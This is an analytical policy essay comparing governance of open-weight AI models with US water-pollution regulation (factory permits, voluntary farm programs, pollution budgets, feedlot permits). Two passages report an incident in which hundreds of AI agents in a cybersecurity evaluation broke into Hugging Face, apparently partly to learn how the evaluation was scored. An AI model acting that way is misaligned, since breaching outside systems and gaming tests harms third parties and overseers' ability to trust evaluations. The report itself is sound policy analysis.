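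According to Özcan and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* has forecast that future open-weight releases will probably help moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The forecast matters because one biological attack could do more damage than all the deepfakes on Civitai. But it should be counted separately from the harms that the IWF and Unit 42 have recorded.

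### What a release adds

If someone does harm with an open-weight model but could have done the same with an older model, a search engine or a closed chatbot, the model's release added nothing. The harm that a release does add is called its marginal risk, and defenders of open weights argue that regulators should consider only that.

OpenAI reasoned this way before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard keeps shifting. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model were 5% more dangerous than the last, each would pass as a negligible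 addition, but after 20 releases the danger would be 2.65 times as high (1.05^20).

The objection is sound, but it concerns where to set the baseline. A regulator could fix the baseline at a particular date, or compare a release with a world in which no developer publishes such a model. Although the first release after a rival's similar one does add little harm, the second baseline is the right one for a rule that binds all developers.

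Marginal risk also differs by harm. It looks large for sexual imagery, because faking such pictures with Photoshop took skill and, as Hawkins and colleagues note, filters often make them harder to produce with closed models. It looks smaller so far for hacking, since the man in Zhuhai did better without AI than with it, and other attackers use closed services. The marginal risk for hacking could grow quickly if open-weight models catch up with the closed models of 2026.

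Closed developers also cause harm without criminals' help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. Recorded Future cites the incident as proof that agents can find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human involvement. The attack did not require open weights, so a ban on publishing them would not have prevented it, but a license that set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models might have.

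### The arithmetic of licensing only some sources

The Hugging Face incident is a reason to license large developers even if open-weight models remain outside the system. The benefit would depend on what share of harm comes from licensed sources, by what percentage licensing cuts that harm, and how much of the prevented harm returns because people switch to unlicensed models.

As with the factories and farms, unlicensed sources end up causing most of the remaining harm. If, for illustration, licensed sources cause 70 of every 100 units of harm and licensing cuts that amount by 90%, 37 units remain, 30 of them from unlicensed sources.

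Licensing has then prevented 63 units of harm. If 30% of that moves to open-weight models, it adds back about 19 units, and 56 remain. In general:

harm remaining = 1 − share × cut × (1 − part that moves)

The table keeps the 90% cut and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of harm from licensed sources | Harm remaining if none moves | Harm remaining if 30% of the prevented harm moves |
|---|---|---|
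| 90% | 19% | 43% |
| 70% | 37% | 56% |
| 30% | 73% | 81% |

The bottom row may be more accurate for AI-generated images of child abuse, since offenders already prefer open models, while the upper rows may suit hacking better. These are guesses, because nobody has measured any of the three inputs.

The first would require a count of harm from downloaded models to compare with the figures that companies such as Anthropic collect, and a common unit for harms as different as a stolen password and an abusive image. The second would require a licensing system to observe. There are only anecdotes about the third. The forums that ban cloud services show that some offenders choose their tools to avoid monitoring. Unit 42 thinks that the controls on Western models probably pushed the attacker it described towards DeepSeek, but he used a foreign company's hosted service rather than a downloaded model,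 so open weights are not the only unlicensed source.

The share of prevented harm that moves to unlicensed sources may matter more than how well licensing works. In the case where 56 units of harm remain, licensing prevents 90% of the harm from licensed sources, and 30% of the prevented harm moves. If licensing prevented all of the harm from licensed sources and 30% still moved, 51 units would remain. If it still prevented 90% but only 15% moved, 46 would remain.

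## What happened when US water law required permits of factories but not of farms?

Nobody knows how much harm would remain if a government licensed only the large AI developers, but the United States has taken a similar approach to water pollution for more than fifty years. It requires permits of factories and relies on plans, grants and subsidies for farms. Congress's auditors have compared how well the two methods worked.

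### Permits for pipes

Before 1972, federal law relied on the states to set quality standards for their waters and then work out which polluters had to cut back. This was hard on a river with several factories, because a regulator who found dead fish had to show whose waste had killed them. The 1972 Clean Water Act made the job simpler by banning any discharge from a point source without a permit, which limited what the factory could release. To prove a violation, an inspector needed little more than a sample from the pipe and a copy of the permit.

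EPA set the basic limits for each industry by working out how little a plant would discharge if it used what the Act called the "best practicable control technology currently available". Every plant of that kind had to meet the limit, even on a clean river. If a river was still too dirty, the state could tighten the permits.

Organic waste uses up the oxygen that fish need. Between 1973 and 1987, industry cut its direct discharge of this waste by 93%. Part of the drop came from companies sending their waste to city sewage plants instead. But those plants also cut their discharge of organic waste by 43% between 1972 and 1996, while taking in 35% more of it.

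### How the law left farms out

In 1977 Congress excluded drainage from irrigated fields from the permit requirement, reversing a court decision that would have required permits for it, according to EPA. In 1987 Congress also excluded "agricultural stormwater", which is rain that runs off farmland. The notes that the US Government Publishing Office prints with the statute give both dates.

The 1987 law treated cities differently, requiring EPA to bring stormwater into the permit system (Fentress 1989, *Nonpoint Source Pollution, Groundwater, and the 1987 Water Quality Act*). A city may therefore need a permit for rain that drains from a street through a storm sewer, while a farmer needs none for rain that drains from a cornfield through a buried pipe. Lawyers still argue about where the farm exclusions end. In February 2026, the petitioners in *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance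 v. Nickels* (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether the irrigation exclusion also covers pollution from other sources that mixes with the farm drainage.

The law spared farms partly for practical reasons. Factories and sewage plants were the obvious problem, and scattered sources such as farms were harder to identify, isolate and control, according to EPA's (2000) water quality report. A factory can add treatment equipment at the end of a pipe, whereas a farmer has to change how they plow, fertilize or graze. Farms also differ so much in their practices and locations that a uniform discharge limit seemed unrealistic, according to Williams (2002), in *When Voluntary, Incentive-Based Controls Fail*.

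The other reasons were political. Almost any rule about runoff also governs how people use land, which Americans generally regard as a local matter. Williams adds that farmers have a powerful lobby and a special place in the public's imagination.

The practical difficulties explain why Congress left open fields out of the permit system, but not why it left out irrigation ditches, which an inspector can sample about as easily as a factory pipe. Large animal feedlots, which are also farms, still needed permits. Politics and local control must therefore account for at least some of the exemption.

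### Plans without powers

Congress did address farm runoff in the 1972 Act. Section 208 told state and local agencies to write a water quality plan for each area. The plans had to include regulatory programs, with land-use requirements, to control runoff from farms, mines, forests and building sites, according to *Section 208 and Section 303 Water Quality Planning and Management* (2011). As written, Section 208 was stricter than the grant program that came later.

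The agencies had two years to finish their first plans. In 1978 GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed their progress in *Water Quality Management Planning Is Not Comprehensive and May Not Be Effective* (Staats, 1978). GAO reported that EPA had approved only five plans by September, two months before the final deadline, and those only in part. The planners often did not know which sources were causing which damage, so 12 of 16 agencies could not properly deal with some of their own priority problems. A polluter could also challenge a limit in court if the agency lacked the data to justify it.

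GAO wanted EPA to collect enough data before it tried unproven remedies across the country. EPA replied that it could spend huge sums on data without cleaning up any water. Both agencies were right. Factory permits had largely avoided this problem because regulators could base limits on treatment technology without knowing what each plant did to the river.

Section 208 planning was also short of money. The government had committed about $232 million to it by the end of fiscal year 1978. Over roughly the same period, Congress appropriated $23 billion, or about 100 times as much, to help cities build the sewage plants they needed to meet their legal obligations. The 1972 Act set no required level of control for nonpoint sources such as farms and provided no money for projects to control them.

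### Grants and subsidies

By 1984, most of EPA's regional offices considered nonpoint pollution the main remaining cause of poor water quality. Congress responded in 1987 with section 319, which gives grants to the states. To qualify, a state must assess its waters and write a program for managing runoff. It then chooses projects, such as fences that keep cattle out of a stream, and looks for landowners willing to take part. Section 319 gives neither EPA nor the states any power to compel landowners to participate.

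Congress promised $400 million over four years, but in 1989 it appropriated $40 million, according to Fentress. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013) reports that the grants have since averaged about $150 million a year, for more than 33,000 water bodies polluted mainly by nonpoint sources. That is about $4,500 a year for each water body.

GAO's *Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2012) surveyed a random sample of 524 managers of completed section 319 projects that had put conservation or cleanup measures in place, and 57% replied. They reported that 72% of the projects had met all their original objectives. About half of the projects' difficulties, such as bad weather, were beyond the staff's control, but staff could have foreseen most of the rest. One state set aside $285,000 to help homeowners repair leaking septic systems, but only one homeowner signed up.

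These results probably overstate the program's success somewhat, because managers were judging their own work and those with failed projects may have been less likely to reply. The objectives were often modest, so a project could succeed by installing the planned number of fences even if the stream did not become clean. The survey also left out projects that did no direct work on the land, although 55% of the projects funded from 2004 to 2010 were mainly for planning, education, monitoring, staff and similar purposes.

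A more demanding measure is how many waters recovered. Between 2000 and December 2011, the grants helped restore 356 water bodies, fully or in part. A partly restored water body meets some, but not all, of the standards it used to fail. At that rate, about 30 a year, restoring 33,000 would take roughly 1,100 years. GAO quotes an EPA estimate of more than 1,000 years, based on past levels of funding and rates of restoration.

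The estimate is only an extrapolation, and it may be too pessimistic. A stream can take years to respond to changes on the land, so some completed projects had yet to show results. The official lists can also miss real improvement. In Washington state, the Jamestown S'Klallam Tribe used about $300,000 of section 319 money and several million dollars from other sources to restore Jimmycomelately Creek. The number of summer chum salmon returning to spawn rose from 7 in 1999 to more than 4,000 in 2010, yet the state still listed the creek as impaired, meaning that it did not meet its water quality standards. But even if the true rate were ten times as high, the work would take more than a century.

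The Department of Agriculture has far more money. Its Environmental Quality Incentives Program, which pays farmers to adopt conservation practices, received $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2012. Only $33 million of that, about 2%, was reserved for water quality in impaired or threatened watersheds. GAO credits the program's practices with significant reductions in farm pollution across the country, although some can send polluted runoff into nearby water if farmers use them badly.

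People outside the department cannot easily check how the payments affect a particular river. A 2008 law forbids the department's staff to reveal which farms take part, or where they are, unless the farmer agrees. EPA got only summaries for areas averaging 10,000 square miles, while a cleanup plan may cover a single stretch of stream. Other farm subsidies work against these payments. The department supports corn growing, and fertilizer for corn is a large part of the pollution that creates a "dead zone" of low-oxygen water in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2011 the zone covered nearly 7,000 square miles.

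### A pollution budget for each water body

The 1972 Act also requires states to calculate a pollution budget, called a total maximum daily load, for each impaired water body. The budget is the most of a pollutant that the water can take in and still meet its standards. States mostly ignored the requirement until environmental groups sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. There were 122 budgets at the end of 1996 and more than 49,000 by 2012.

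A budget has three parts:

total allowed = share for point sources + share for nonpoint sources + margin of safety

The margin covers uncertainty about how the pollutant affects the water. Take the river from the earlier example, after permits have cut the factories' discharge. Suppose the river can absorb 25 tons a year, and the state divides that amount as follows.

| | Now (tons a year) | Allowed (tons a year) | What makes it happen |
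|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 6 | 5 | Stricter permits |
| Farms | 40 | 18 | Mostly grants and persuasion |
| Margin of safety | – | 2 | – |
| Total | 46 | 25 | |

The farms need to cut their pollution by 55%, but the budget doesn't require any farmer to do it. If the factories comply and the farms change nothing, the river still gets 45 tons of pollution. The state can't solve this by tightening the factories' permits, because the farms alone would exceed the limit even if every factory closed.

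Real budgets can be more lopsided. One in California allowed point sources 5.5 pounds of nitrogen a day and allotted nonpoint sources 8.5 pounds, a 90% cut from about 84. Some budgets also leave it largely unclear who should act. The one for Mariposa Lake in Iowa set a single phosphorus limit for 580 acres of farmland, without identifying which fields polluted the most.

Under EPA's guidance, a budget covering both point and nonpoint sources should include "reasonable assurances" that the nonpoint cuts will happen. GAO asked water experts to review 25 budgets, 13 of which fell under this guidance. Five included no assurances, but EPA had approved them anyway. The experts judged the evidence insufficient in six others and disagreed about the last two. The sample is too small to represent the whole country, but the experts did not agree that any of the 13 budgets had enough evidence that the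 nonpoint cuts would happen.

EPA tried to fix this in 2000 with a rule that would have required a list of specific actions, a schedule and firmer assurances. States objected to the cost, and farm groups questioned whether EPA had any authority over runoff. Industry feared new controls, while environmental groups thought the deadlines were too distant. Congress barred EPA from spending money on the rule for two years, and EPA withdrew it in 2002.

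### Whether the targets were met

In 2013, GAO asked the responsible state officials about a random sample of 191 of these budgets, all more than five years old, and received answers for 177. Where the officials knew the outcome, 83% of the budgets had met their targets for point sources and 20% had met those for nonpoint sources.

The officials did not know whether the target had been met for 36% of the point-source budgets and 48% of the nonpoint ones. The last column below therefore gives a range. The lower figure assumes that every unknown budget missed its target, and the higher one assumes that every unknown budget met it.

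| Type of source | Outcome known | Target met, where known | Possible range for all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 64% | 83% | 53% to 89% |
| Nonpoint | 52% | 20% | 10% to 58% |

The ranges overlap slightly, but the true figures would match only if nearly all the unknown nonpoint targets were met and nearly all the unknown point-source targets were missed, which is very unlikely. The lack of information also matters, because a state can't judge whether its voluntary program works without knowing whether farm pollution has fallen.

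Another weakness of the comparison is that the factories had easier targets. GAO cites an EPA study of 399 point-source limits set by 100 budgets. In 68% of cases, the existing permit already satisfied the new limit. Many factories therefore met their targets because of what permits had achieved over the previous decades, while many farms were starting from scratch. The gap between 83% and 20% is good evidence that the permit system as a whole worked better than the voluntary one, but it doesn't show how much farms would have improved under permits.

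The officials' explanations do suggest the voluntary approach was a large part of the problem. They said the discrepancy existed mainly because people had carried out few or none of the actions planned for nonpoint sources. Landowners had adopted all the necessary practices for only 1% of the budgets, and no more than half the practices for 79%. Of the 67 officials who added written comments, 46 said they could not get landowners and others to take part, and 42 mentioned a lack of money.

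National figures are consistent with this. In August 2013, EPA classed as impaired 53% of the river miles and 67% of the lake acres that states had assessed, with runoff from farms and cities among the leading causes. By 2012, however, the states had assessed only 28% of all river miles and 43% of all lake acres. If they started with the waters they suspected were impaired, the true share of impaired water would be lower.

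### The case for voluntary programs

A farmer usually knows better than a federal official which corner of a field floods and which practice would suit it. Uniform rules can waste money on farms that barely pollute, and they tend to provoke resentment and lawsuits. Williams accepts much of this criticism, though he favors enforceable federal requirements. Cooperation has also produced successes, such as the salmon in Washington and many of the 356 restored water bodies.

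Grants can attract other money. According to EPA's section 319 guidelines (2024), state, local and federal partners added eight dollars for every dollar of project funding. But EPA took this figure from success stories, where a water body had recovered enough to come off a state's list of impaired waters. A project without partners would be less likely to succeed in this way, so the average for all projects is probably lower.

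Supporters can also argue that the voluntary approach has never had a fair trial because Congress underfunded it. The survey partly supports them, since officials said that funding was sufficient for only 14% of the budgets. In Pennsylvania, one year of grants brought the phosphorus in a recreational lake to within 25% of the target, and officials expected to reach the target with a second year of funding.

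But more money would not be enough where people don't want it, as the state with $285,000 for septic repairs found. Officials reported willing landowners for only about a third of the budgets. Those who volunteer may also own land where the work does less to reduce pollution. Idaho paid for work on an eroding creek because the owner was willing, although the creek added relatively little pollution to the wider watershed. More useful projects stalled because the landowners saw no benefit to their farming.

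A voluntary program can work on every farm that joins and still leave the river over its pollution budget if too few farms join. In the example river, if farms that produce a third of the runoff join and halve their pollution, the farm total falls from 40 tons to about 33. Even if those farms eliminated their pollution, the other farms would still put in about 27 tons, and the budget allows 18.

Higher payments might persuade more farmers, but Williams doubts that taxpayers would approve the very large increase needed. He also warns that paying people to stop polluting encourages the idea that they have a right to pollute. He proposes keeping the subsidies but adding minimum requirements that a regulator can enforce.

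Requirements help only if someone enforces them. For more than 40 years, Pennsylvania has required farms to have plans for controlling soil erosion, yet officials told GAO that the state's environmental department had never enforced the law. Sediment had impaired nearly 1,000 stretches of water in the state, and two of them had recovered.

When Congress created section 319 in 1987, some members described the voluntary approach as a starting point, to be changed if it did not significantly improve water quality. In 2013 GAO concluded that it had not and asked Congress to consider revising the approach. Congress had not acted by April 2017, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". As of December 2023, EPA still had no plans for the stronger rules on pollution budgets that GAO wanted. The members had set no deadline in 1987 and had not defined what would count as failure. A law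 that relies on voluntary measures for AI users could state in advance which results, by which date, would bring binding rules into force.

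## How closely does open-weight AI use resemble diffuse pollution?

The failure of voluntary measures to curb farm pollution is a warning for AI only to the extent that open-weight AI use resembles that pollution. In both cases, the sources are numerous and varied, each source's contribution is hard to observe, harm is hard to trace, and a few suppliers serve many users. But the two also differ in at least six ways, most of which affect the choice of remedy.

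### Earlier comparisons

Legal scholars compared digital harms with pollution well before today's chatbots. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, credited Dennis Hirsch and Michael Froomkin with earlier versions of the idea, which treated lost privacy as the pollution. He argued that the misuse of personal data also harms the public at large, for example by distorting elections. He wrote that private lawsuits fail against such misuse, as they did against industrial pollution, because the cause is hard to prove by the time someone is injured.

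*Is AI the new plastic?* (Shah, 2025) and Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (Caroline Baxter, 2026) compare AI to plastic, which spread through the economy before people understood the damage and is now very hard to remove. Baxter notes that EPA's 2024 national strategy on plastic pollution is non-binding.

These writers mostly have in mind harm that companies cause as a side effect of selling something useful. Farm runoff fits that description well, but only part of the harm from open-weight models does.

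### What the two problems share

The people who modify AI models range from hobbyists and academics to multinational corporations, and some of them mean harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) concludes that no single rule is likely to suit them all. Uniform limits for farms faced the same objection. Modifiers are harder to regulate than farmers because they are harder to find. A farm stays in one place and has an owner in the land records, whereas a program for modifiers modeled on the water grants would first have to locate the people it was meant to help.

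Measuring what someone does with a model on a home computer is as hard as measuring the runoff from one field. Sokhansanj's *AI Goes Off the Grid* calls such models "invisible to regulators". On farms, a common substitute for measurement is to regulate how farmers work, because an inspector can see whether a farmer has fenced the cattle out of the stream. Such rules would be harder to enforce for AI use, because inspectors would have nothing similar to look at.

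Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because the link between a harm and a modified model is so hard to prove. This difficulty is a problem for any remedy that depends on finding the person responsible.

Fertilizer and open-weight models both come from a small number of suppliers, which is the most useful similarity. Users also continue to depend on the original developer. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built Llama 3 from the weights of Llama 2, because Meta did not publish the training data. A rule for suppliers can therefore affect everyone who later buys their fertilizer or downloads their next model. This may not last. According to *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), small, hidden and decentralized models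 increasingly threaten the assumption that dangerous AI comes from large developers whom a government can track.

### Free copies and deliberate harm

Farmers have to buy fertilizer every season, so a regulator who taxes it or changes its formula affects most use within a year or two. A farmer who uses twice as much also pays twice the tax. Model weights don't run out, and a copy costs almost nothing. One download might serve one person for a decade or a million people in a week, so a charge on the file would bear no relation to how much the model is used. The closest equivalent to a seasonal purchase is computing power. For models too large for a home computer, this makes cloud providers a possible point of control.

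Runoff is also a by-product of farming. Fertilizer that washes into a river is wasted money, so farmers have some reason to accept advice, and a subsidy may be enough to persuade them. A fraudster using an open-weight model profits from the harm itself, so advice won't help, and paying people to stop committing fraud would give others a reason to start. If voluntary programs disappointed among farmers, who did not set out to pollute, they are even less likely to work on deliberate wrongdoers.

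Policies for diffuse pollution may suit AI users who cause harm by accident. *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) describes how professionals copy errors from AI tools into documents that others then rely on. By March 2026, a database of court cases involving AI fabrications had 979 entries. A scientific journal retracted an article with 18 references that nobody could verify. Haber argues that existing rules handle this badly because they focus on institutions or deliberate misconduct, while the errors come from individuals who meant no harm.

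Haber's examples mostly involve hosted tools such as ChatGPT, but open-weight models make the same kinds of mistakes. People who modify a model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. Most lawyers don't want to cite nonexistent cases, and most people who modify models don't want to make them less safe, so training and free checking tools could help both groups. Haber considers such errors hard to attribute, but the difficulty varies. A court filing carries a lawyer's name, whereas a flaw in AI-written code can spread through many programs before anyone notices it.

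### Harms that add up and harms that don't

The damage fertilizer does to a river depends mainly on the total amount. If 36 of 40 similar farms stop polluting, the river receives 90% less fertilizer, and it hardly matters which four continue. If most people who misuse open-weight AI stop, the remaining harm can depend greatly on who continues.

Suppose that 10,000 people misuse open-weight models in a year and each causes $10,000 of damage, for a total of $100 million. Another five have the skill and determination to attempt something far worse, each with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from those five is $1 billion (5 × 0.02 × $10 billion), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

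| Measure | Expected damage prevented | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6% |
| Stop 90% of ordinary misusers | $90 million (8%) | 9.6% |
| Halve the chance of success for each of the five | $500 million (45%) | 4.9% |

The measure in the second row would look very successful in the statistics because it stops about nine in ten misusers, but it would do nothing about the worst case. A program that reported success as section 319 managers did, by the share of projects that met their objectives, could miss that failure completely.

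The result depends on the invented figure of 2%. If each of the five had a 0.02% chance instead, their expected damage would be only $10 million, and stopping 90% of ordinary misusers would prevent 82% of the total. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A government that takes the higher figure seriously should concentrate on what the models can do, while one that believes the lower figure should concentrate on common crimes such as fraud.

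Farms can also cause sudden disasters, such as a burst manure lagoon that can kill the fish in a stream overnight. But a regulator can find a large feedlot in advance and require a permit, whereas the five people in the example look like any other users until they act.

Small harms still matter when they add up. Third Bit's *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026) points out that no single tank of leaded gasoline caused a measurable injury, yet together they lowered the intelligence of a generation of children. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that smaller AI risks could also build up until they pass a critical threshold. For cumulative harm, the lessons from water pollution apply almost unchanged, and getting more people to take part does help.

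### No river to sample

Officials can measure the total pollution in a river, and it can also be estimated nationally. *Reviving Federal Common Law to Remedy Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Sakati, 2025) reports that nonpoint sources cause about half of US water pollution and degrade at least 80,000 miles of rivers and streams. There is no agreed total for AI harm, so a government can't set an overall limit on it, as states do for pollution in a river, or charge users according to the total.

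*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI's effects on health with methods from air-pollution research, which separates the pollution in the shared environment from the amount each person takes in. It notes that researchers have established protocols for air pollution but not for AI. Much of what is known about AI use comes from companies' records of their own users, and the paper compares relying on these records to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. For a downloaded model, there may be no such records.

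They also stress that AI, unlike air pollution, can do good as well as harm, so total use is a poor measure of damage. Measures of AI's inputs have the same problem. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already record how much electricity and water data centers consume. But those records don't show whether the electricity was used to answer a medical question or to write a fraudulent letter.

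Better monitoring of AI use would raise a privacy problem that monitoring rivers doesn't. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, observes that anyone can set up a pollution sensor without permission, whereas conversations with language models are private. Tang argues that few people would accept monitoring of those conversations unless a trusted intermediary could report the risks without revealing what anyone said.

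Even conspicuous incidents may be left out of official counts. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident might not cover July's break-in at Hugging Face, because "property" appears to mean physical objects and the agents that broke in damaged none. The European Commission has acknowledged that the definition fits AI models poorly.

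Measuring each harm separately is more realistic than measuring one total. States similarly set separate pollution budgets for phosphorus and sediment in the same lake. A government could track how many deepfake models are on public sites, how many abusive images watchdogs find and how much money fraud victims report losing in surveys. The first two figures would miss private copies, and the third would include fraud committed without AI. But a law that promised binding rules if voluntary measures failed would need figures like these to define failure.

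### Old phosphorus and old weights

Crops seldom take up all the phosphorus that farmers spread. Much of the surplus binds to the soil, where it can build up for decades. Rain keeps carrying some of it into streams after the farmer has cut back. Suppose a field holds 1,000 kilograms of surplus phosphorus and gets no more fertilizer. If it loses 2% of what remains each year, it loses 20 kilograms in the first year and still loses about 13 kilograms a year after 20 years (20 × 0.98^20).

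The weights already published are a similar stock. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, people would still have the copies they had downloaded. A control on new releases could work as planned and still show little effect for years, so a legislature shouldn't judge it by the next year's crime figures alone.

Old weights are worse than old phosphorus in one way, because use doesn't deplete them. They can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to modify them. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

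On the other hand, new models displace old ones, often within months. Makers of deepfake models, for example, quickly switched to Flux after its release. Outsiders can't easily build the next generation from published weights, so a government gets another chance to act before each new generation is released. In the United States, published weights may also count as protected speech, an objection that fertilizer makers can't raise against limits on their product.

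New models displace old ones because they do what users want better. If regulation makes new models useless for crime, ordinary users will switch but criminals will keep the old ones. Old models can stay popular even without this reason to keep them. Qwen2 and Gemma2, two of the three model families that led the SentinelLABS scan, date from 2024.

How much it matters that old models remain in use probably depends on the harm. A hacker's old model becomes less useful as companies fix the weaknesses it can find, so controls on new releases could gradually reduce the danger. An image generator that already produces convincing fakes will keep producing them, and controls would mostly prevent the fakes from getting better.

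Regulators can also control future releases only where they have authority over the developer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of evading detection while copying a rival system's abilities through large numbers of queries. If he is right, developers who publish their models' weights can sometimes copy the abilities of a model whose weights are private.

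### Drugs, aircraft and explosives

Williams and colleagues draw on other industries in which a product can become dangerous after it leaves its original maker.

| Precedent | What the law requires | What it captures better than runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | The maker of a copy must show that it is equivalent to the original, for example in active ingredient and strength | Someone other than the original maker produces the new version |
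| Aircraft modification | Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must test how the change affects the whole aircraft | A small change can have unexpected effects elsewhere |
| Chemicals and food | Sellers of explosive ingredients must check buyers, and food businesses must record their suppliers and customers | Some buyers mean harm, and a product passes through many hands |

The drug and aircraft rules would suit a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its doctors. The hospital could show that its version still refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original, and regulators could ask for less evidence when the change was minor. But both sets of rules start from an original product that a regulator has already approved, and no US statute yet requires approval for AI models. The rules also depend on pharmacies and airlines to refuse unapproved products, while a modified model can go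 straight from its maker to a criminal.

The explosives rule is the closest parallel to AI because it covers a product that can do both kinds of harm. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer that pollutes water when small amounts wash off many farms. It is also a bomb ingredient, and one buyer can use it to kill many people. EU law therefore requires sellers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions.

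Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers might similarly have to vet people who want to significantly modify their models. This could work while a model stays on the developer's servers, but not once its weights are public. An approved buyer who gives away a bag of ammonium nitrate must go back to the seller for more, but someone who shares a model file still has it, and so does everyone who receives a copy.

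## Can permits and standards be extended to many small users?

Congress left most farms out of the permit system partly because they were too numerous and varied for individual permits. EPA has since found ways to regulate many small sources, with mixed results. It can issue one permit for a class of operators, set rules for how people work instead of limits on what they discharge, and target the places that pollute most. These methods could suit businesses that offer open-weight models to the public, but they would do much less to regulate someone who uses a model alone at home.

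### One permit, many operators

An official writes an ordinary permit by studying one factory and setting terms for it. An agency can instead write a general permit, which sets one list of conditions for a whole group of operators, and each operator joins by sending a short form called a notice of intent.

EPA's *2026 Pesticide General Permit*, in force since October 31, requires even less of most people. It applies to those who spray against mosquitoes, water weeds, forest insects and other pests where the pesticide can reach water. Most are covered automatically, so they must follow the permit's conditions but don't have to contact EPA. Some must file a notice, including everyone whose spraying might affect protected species.

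Extending permits to many small users costs the regulator little, but it leaves the regulator knowing little about most of them. About 502,000 facilities hold federal water permits, according to *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025) by ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Regulators did some compliance monitoring at roughly 38,000 of them in 2024, or about 8%. If regulators picked facilities at random each year at that rate, a facility would have about a one-in-three chance of being checked during a five-year permit.

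The system therefore relies heavily on permit holders to measure and report their own discharges. Many of the reports are public, and the Clean Water Act lets private citizens sue violators. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warns companies in *Water Issues on the Horizon in the Second Half of 2026* that citizen groups increasingly use these records to find targets. Without measurements, officials and citizens have little evidence of violations. In *Food & Water Watch v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected a general permit for large animal feedlots in Idaho because it required too little monitoring to show whether the feedlots obeyed its limits.

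Some pollution does not come from a pipe that can be sampled. Large feedlots store manure in tanks or open lagoons and spread it on fields, where rain can carry it into a stream. Permits for feedlots therefore rely on practice standards. The farmer writes a plan for storing manure, disposing of dead animals, and spreading manure on each field.

In 2003, EPA required these plans but neither reviewed them nor made them part of the permit. The Fifth Circuit's *National Pork Producers Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011) recounts that a different appeals court rejected this approach in 2005. The 2005 court reasoned that a plan limits pollution only through the restrictions it contains, so EPA had to review the plans and include their terms in the permits. A rule that let AI deployers write their own safety plans and keep them on file without review would have the same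 weakness.

### Why most large feedlots have no federal permit

Only 6,772 of the 21,279 large and medium feedlots in the US, or 32%, had a federal permit at the end of 2024, according to EPA's *NPDES CAFO Permitting Status Report* (2025). The share was this low even though feedlots should be easy to regulate, since the Clean Water Act names them as point sources and a site with 1,000 cattle is hard to hide. It also varied widely between states.

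| State | Large and medium feedlots | With a federal permit |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 459 | 459 |
| Wisconsin | 346 | 343 |
| Iowa | 3,938 | 162 |
| North Carolina | 1,222 | 14 |
| Indiana | 846 | 0 |

Only feedlots that discharge need a permit, and in 2008 EPA estimated that about 75% of feedlots did. If that is still true, roughly 16,000 feedlots need a permit and more than 9,000 of those don't have one. These figures are rough because the estimate is old and some states, including North Carolina, regulate feedlots mainly through state permits. Some of the counts also look odd, such as Oregon's report of 355 permits for 130 feedlots.

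Court rulings explain much of the gap. EPA's 2003 rule required every large feedlot to apply for a permit unless it could show that it had no potential to discharge. The 2005 ruling struck this down as well, because the Act covers only actual discharges. EPA tried again in 2008 with a rule for feedlots that "propose to discharge", including those built or run in a way that would result in a discharge. The Fifth Circuit rejected that in 2011. According to Taft's *Something Smells at EPA*, the court held that EPA could regulate only feedlots that discharge.

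Environmental groups then asked EPA to presume that certain feedlots discharge pollutants unless their owners show otherwise (EPA letter, 2023). EPA refused, and the Ninth Circuit let the refusal stand (DTN, *Ninth Circuit Ends CAFO Regs Lawsuit*, 2025).

These rulings partly brought back the problem Congress had tried to solve in 1972, because an official often has to find a discharge before requiring a permit. A farmer who discharges without a permit risks heavy penalties, but only if someone finds out. An EPA investigation found that Iowa had no adequate program for determining which unpermitted feedlots needed permits, according to In These Times' *These Poop Lagoons Can Poison Waterways, but Regulation Is Patchy*.

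State policy also matters. The national share of feedlots with permits rose from 29% to 32% in one year, and nearly all of the increase came from Mississippi. EPA's *NPDES CAFO Permitting Status Report* (2024) listed 54 permits for 433 feedlots in the state, and a year later the count was 589 permits for 589 feedlots. Whether Mississippi permitted hundreds of farms or changed how it counts them, farmers' behavior alone is unlikely to explain such a jump.

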